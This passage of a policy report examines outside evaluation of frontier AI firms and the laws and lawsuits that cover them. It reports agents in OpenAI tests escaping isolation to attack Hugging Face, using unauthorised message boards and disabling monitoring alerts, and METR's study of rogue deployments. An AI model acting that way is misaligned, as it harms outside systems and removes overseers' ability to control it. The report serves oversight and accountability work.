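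An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research states on its list of tests that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal is more useful than a vague pass because readers are less likely to mistake it for reassurance.

In a review of evidence, the evaluator reads the developer's own case for safety and judges whether the facts support it. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR can then disagree in public, as it did in May 2026 when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report had concluded about automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

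METR published this about a company whose cooperation it needs, which is good evidence that a review can be independent. But reviews can fall behind the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had already given selected organisations the stronger Mythos Preview in April.

An audit of conduct checks whether the company does what it claims to do. Like an internal auditor, the evaluator needs records that the company did not prepare for the audit, including messages between staff. Of the work outsiders do, this is the least common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the company's outside work as evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by experts. Even when done well, these may not reveal whether the company broke its own rules.

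People have confused testing with auditing since at least GPT-4. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested early versions of that model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC's warning that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version and further training by ARC. METR described its early work with developers as informal pilots, without formal commitments on access.

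Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing. It launched in January 2026 with *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 47 co-authors that defined four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous checking at level 4, which is designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If every published assessment carried a level, readers could tell a brief review of selected models from an examination of the whole company. Most evaluation arrangements in 2026 would probably rank near the bottom of the scale.

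### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's broadest project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

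METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information could appear in the public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

Any company could leave METR's pilot silently before it approved the release of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but outsiders would not necessarily know if a fifth had withdrawn because METR found something alarming. The companies most likely to leave are those with the worst results, so a silent exit could make the industry look safer than it is. METR would probably have had fewer participants without this option, and it says that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability.

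METR also openly describes its own restraint. It flagged a company's redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and was fairly reluctant to contest them. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices are ordinary caution, but METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. That is a bigger loss, because a customer or legislator would like to know which of the four was doing worst.

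### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the agreed scope can affect what outside evaluators examine. Wijk and colleagues agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the last question, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the attack. This was fair because some tasks were impossible, but it also directed attention to the test and away from the training.

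The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage. It also excluded events before 26 June, by which time agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about a month. The reviewers could therefore give a detailed account of the attack but not of its causes. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

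METR had described a much larger investigation the day before the agreement. The Decoder reports that it would involve rerunning the models in similar situations, reconstructing the incidents from complete records, interviewing staff and tracing the behaviour to particular training runs. This could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days and could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had encrypted the model and restricted access after the attack.

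The reviewers got much better evidence by going back. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited them to return. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the most important improvement in the report depended on an invitation it didn't have to make.

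Even with access to all the data, the three reviewers could not read it all themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They did not catch any analysis agents lying, but could not rule it out. Using a rival's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to agree to show it unredacted transcripts.

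The reviewers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased others. They were allowed to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else that mattered to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where noted. They also admitted that, when drafting the report, they took into account the risk that a harsh one would discourage developers from inviting investigators in future.

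METR and Redwood had weaker publication rights in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. There is good reason to keep successful attacks on a monitoring system secret, but disclosing that a redaction exists would not help anyone attack it.

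### Anthropic's three tiers

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports and said that it redacted confidential information.

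Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute publicly.
- Those in the top tier have access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the middle tier.

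METR is in the top tier. Its six people have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR still cannot see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information. The limit on privileged information could matter most after an accident. If Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry, their findings might be privileged, and METR would have to reconstruct events from whatever else it could see. Without customer data, METR can learn more about how employees use Claude than about how the public does.

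SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In September, Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see.

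It makes sense to give a new evaluator less access until it has shown that it can keep secrets. But Anthropic could still let it publish its conclusions from the start, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish and hopes for promotion to a better tier has two reasons to soften its criticism.

### OpenAI's four assessors

When Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, he spoke of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, who writes the thezvi blog, quotes the terms at length. They differ a great deal:

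- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR sets its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
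- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire's researchers analyse the models' internal computations to help with monitoring and debugging. Their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, although they will publish some findings.

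Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assessment. Zvi says it is much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. This is no reason to distrust Goodfire's science, but OpenAI should not count the company's work as an outside check.

Apollo's publication terms are reasonably good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Information from conversations with employees is harder to publish, because Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

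Critics mainly object that the assessors can see too little of the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains.

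This last rule could do a lot of damage. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored an alert is the kind of person an assessor should hear from, but she would have to accept that her employer will learn of the contact. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face reviewers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

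Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.) METR proposed in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

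OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking particular safety claims.

OpenAI has a point about usefulness, since its largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour, and a specialist team with the right records may learn more there than a general inspector with employee-level access. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and this arrangement does not provide that. A lack of standards also doesn't explain why the arrangement differs from Anthropic's, since Anthropic had none either.

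As Zvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned work in 2027 comes closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

| | METR's pilot | Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | February to March 2026 | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | Announced 15 October | Signed 16 November |
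| Who chose the evaluator | METR ran it; four companies took part | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | None to METR | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None to METR | None to METR |
| What it sees | Best internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Message-board data and about 1,300 transcripts | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and tests, depending on the assessor |
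| Staff interviews | Companies answered METR's questions | Nine researchers | METR had asked for private interviews | Apollo: approved staff, others on request |
| Redactions | Any non-public information; METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | Any non-public information; reviewers could flag important gaps | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo: confidential information; it can explain the effect |
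| Company approval of the report | No | No, apart from redactions | No veto over findings | Apollo: no veto over unfavourable findings |
| Account | METR | Wijk and colleagues | NDTV | Zvi; Boise State Public Radio |

### Hiding the questions from the company

Evaluators also want to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees the questions in a test for biological weapons knowledge, it can train the model to do well on them without making the model safer. The developer, in turn, wants to keep the model's weights private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", because each side needs something that the other would prefer not to share.

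In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a double-blind test of a Gemini model, in which the evaluator's questions were run on the model inside a secure computation meant to protect both. DeepMind researchers William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The technique also seems fast enough to use, as MINT Lab reports that the secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute.

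A government could use such a test to ask questions based on classified information without showing the questions to the company. But the method works much better for fixed lists of questions than for the kind of testing that found the worst problems of 2026. An expert trying to break a safeguard watches how the model responds and changes her approach, sometimes for days. Someone also has to confirm that the model in the secure environment is the one customers will get. Even a fully private test of Gemini would not show whether Google's staff had ignored an alert.

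### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Both test some models before release, but they depend on developers' cooperation because they cannot require access to a model or time to test it.

OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that outside testers it had hired had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that version before release. It concludes that nobody outside the company knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release, which is slightly overstated because there was other evidence about the model. But the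 public had only OpenAI's account of the safeguard that AISI was trying to check.

A tester needs the finished product because late changes can repair or break a safeguard. An agreement could require the developer to supply the final version a fixed number of days before launch, and to restart the count if it changes the safeguards. Without such a rule, delays in the developer's schedule reduce the time left for testing. The European Union's code of practice refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but does not specify what that means in practice.

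Testing before release also doesn't guarantee that the public learns the results before release. METR published its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. The summary is useful to customers deciding whether to adopt the model, but it came too late for an outside expert to spot a mistake in the tests and persuade Anthropic to delay the launch.

Government evaluators have some advantages over private ones. Their staff may hold security clearances, so they can test for dangers that the law forbids a company to study fully. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need a developer's money, but they do need its goodwill as long as access is voluntary. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country might also prefer that the government's institute not embarrass those companies, a pressure that METR doesn't face.

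### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company will carry its secrets to another. According to The Indian Express, they have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule is fairly reasonable, though it would make it harder to find specialists, who are already scarce, and to compare companies. Having an employee sit in on interviews would be much worse, because staff would be less likely to criticise their managers in front of a colleague.

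METR is an attractive target for attackers because it holds confidential information from several competing developers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups of its staff. Even so, earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR disclosed both incidents in August and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to meet strict security requirements before sharing confidential information with it.

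The hard cases are facts that are both valuable to rivals and relevant to safety. Suppose a new training method, which is a trade secret, makes a model more capable but also more likely to cheat. If the developer redacts the method, readers learn that the model cheats but not why, so they can't judge whether the next model will too.

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 offers a good compromise. Anthropic let METR (2026) read the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions against published criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its reasons were sound. The public couldn't see the redacted passages, but an outside evaluator had compared the two versions. This arrangement protects trade secrets almost as well as publishing nothing would, and it leaves a developer little excuse for controlling the evaluator's conclusions.

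Some existing contracts allow much less. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but "confidential" can cover nearly everything an evaluator learns. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions: independent control over findings, broad access and protection against retaliation, which could simply mean not being invited back.

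The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more cautious. It regards outside assessment as a complement to companies' own tests "where appropriate", and lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. This flexibility is convenient for testing a new model but is a poor rule for auditing a company's conduct, because the company could decide that an audit was inappropriate when it had the most to hide.

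### Who should pay?

METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models and free tokens to run them. The Hugging Face review used about $400,000 worth of tokens in six days. METR would have struggled to pay for that much on every project. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a non-profit but about two-thirds of a day's revenue for OpenAI.

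METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs access that only the developers can give. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's own account of its restraint supports her claim.

A developer can also pay an evaluator directly, as companies pay their financial auditors. Such fees would attract more firms and let them hire more people, but a firm that depended on one client would be reluctant to lose it. Donors can support work that no company wants, though they have their own interests and may stop giving. Governments can fund their own institutes, which then depend on current politics.

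Under a levy, developers would fund outside evaluators without choosing them. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators to companies and rotate them every few years. The cost would be small. A 0.1% levy on what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $27 million.

The fund would do little if a developer could still turn away the evaluator assigned to it, so the agreement creating the fund would also have to require access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, leaves the question of access open. It lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how the evaluations should work. OpenAI now cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

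## What does the law require, and who can enforce it?

Regulators and courts, unlike outside evaluators, don't need a developer's permission to look inside the company. The European Union and three American states now have laws for frontier developers, which mostly require a company to write a safety framework, follow it, and tell the government when certain things go wrong. None of these laws requires official approval before a company trains or releases a model. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, it used much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

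### Current and coming duties

California was the first state to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws follow the same template, so a developer can write one framework that largely covers all three.

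The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has little detail on safety, so a separate Code of Practice supplies it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

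The table follows the official texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. For Illinois, it combines Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

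| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million too | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Mainly large frontier developers, on closely similar definitions |
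| What they publish | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model |
| Incidents they report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
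| Internal use | Largely outside the Act if purely internal | Risk summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Regular risk summaries to the state |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Annual independent audit |
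| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for later violations |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A page of general principles might therefore satisfy California's requirement but not New York's.

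New York also comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its safeguards, so the state could not refuse a filing because a model was dangerous. Large developers also share the cost of the new office that will run the scheme. This charge is a modest version of the levy that could pay for outside evaluators.

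Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, as many already do, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to break.

The revenue test also weakens enforcement. California and New York require small developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but the main penalties, including the $1 million penalty for failing to report, apply only to large developers.

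### Would a developer have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Perhaps not in California. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

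The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage, the law's threshold for a catastrophe without mass casualties. The remaining criterion is deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's isolation, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring those tests, so there was little monitoring for them to evade through deception. SB 53 also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply, though this is open to argument.

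A later episode fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The developer is still the first to judge whether such behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

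New York's time limit for reporting an incident is shorter than California's and may also start earlier. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California gives it 15 days from when it "discovers" the incident, and a company might claim that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended.

The EU's Code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The breach need not cause mass casualties, so this provision fits what happened in July better. However, the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had never released the research models that led the attack.

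California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Secrecy makes sense for unfixed software flaws, but it also prevents customers from finding out which developers repeatedly lose control of their agents.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The RAISE Act has almost identical wording. For example, these provisions would cover Anthropic's use of Claude to write code and run experiments.

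A company has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in the autumn, no matter how much its own staff used the model.

The confidential summaries are the state's main way of learning about such models. They are useful but have two limits. First, the developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state sees the company's conclusions but not the evidence. Second, SB 53 doesn't define internal use. Letting employees write software with a model clearly qualifies, but testing an experimental model on hacking tasks could count as development instead. The summaries might then leave out the kind of work that went wrong in July.

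European law is weaker on models used only inside a company. The introduction to the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could hardly claim this exclusion for a model that runs safety tests on its commercial products, but could more easily claim it for an experimental model that it trains, studies and deletes.

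### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on what auditors can access and what developers must publish about the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own statements to independent verification.

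Mandatory audits should bring outsiders closer to auditing a company's conduct, because a developer can't decline to take part. But the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, so if the framework is weak, a developer could pass with no violations even though its model is dangerous. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The duty doesn't start until 2028, so the first audits will come too late for any model on sale in 2026.

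Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. AB 1405's approach is safer because protection from lawsuits would be valuable, and developers would naturally prefer whichever certifier granted it most readily.

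### The White House Accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, among other measures. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

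The accord and the Illinois law both involve outside audits. From 2028, a company that refused an audit would be breaking the law in Illinois, while refusing one under the accord would only embarrass it. The accord could still have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, a state could sue it for deceiving them, which is roughly how California is treating OpenAI's statements about its safeguards.

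A federal law could replace the state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, a provision in a defence bill would have blocked state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute.

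Congress had apparently still not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules, which would spare developers from dealing with a different regulator in each state. A federal law with annual audits would strengthen the system, but one that replaced the state laws with something like the accord would remove most of American developers' enforceable duties.

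### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

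His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

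OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. The number would be much more informative if OpenAI disclosed what happened in each case.

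The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to do so, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has publicly promised openness about the attack. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

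Pusateri also objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. Other companies' agents did break into outside systems, but that wouldn't excuse any violation by OpenAI, and California may yet act against other developers. Bonta told a conference in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

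The claim about misleading statements is probably easier to prove. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive, only that its statements were likely to deceive. The state can compare OpenAI's promises with its technical report, in which OpenAI admits that warnings came weeks before the attack. OpenAI's best reply may be that its assurances concerned its released products. The nuisance claim is more ambitious, because the state is asking a court to treat a way of doing research as a danger to the public. If the claim succeeds, the same reasoning would apply even to a developer that had promised nothing.

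The parties will also have to settle how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an alert on OpenAI's own systems, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company looks better if it found its own mistake, even a week late, than if it learned of it from the victim.

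SB 53 is not among the statutes named on the complaint's first page. This may be because the incident fits the law's definitions poorly, although its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could have been relevant. No court had ruled on any of the claims by late November.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the product's dangers. The Florida Attorney General also wants a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

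The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* counts ten claims in the lawsuit and considers the two product liability claims the most consequential. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the company was careless. If a court treats ChatGPT as a defective product, the company may be liable even if it took reasonable care. That would encourage developers to fix dangerous behaviour before release, because showing that they had run all the usual tests would no longer be a complete defence.

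Individuals and foreign governments are suing as well. In November 2025, two campaigning law groups filed seven cases in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Unlike California's case, which is about people who may never have used the product, these cases concern what a developer owes its users and the people around them.

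Four non-profits are seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), accuses the companies of developing systems they cannot control. Its examples include incidents involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, among them a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The suit will probably be harder to win than Bonta's, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they themselves lost money or property, while the attorney general doesn't. Private plaintiffs also can't collect civil penalties.

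The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices across the United States, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and others, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can usually obtain an order to stop a first deceptive practice, but not a fine. A coalition of state attorneys general had already requested information from OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

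The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information. A developer that answered the Commission with blog posts and redacted messages would take a much larger financial risk than one that did the same in California.

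### What would the penalties cost?

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, about what OpenAI would earn in four quarters like its third in 2026. It would take in roughly $76,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law: $2,500 for each of 80 violations, per defendant | $200,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| SB 53: maximum for one violation | $1 million | About 13 minutes |
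| RAISE Act: maximum for one repeat violation | $3 million | About 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | About 11 days |

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

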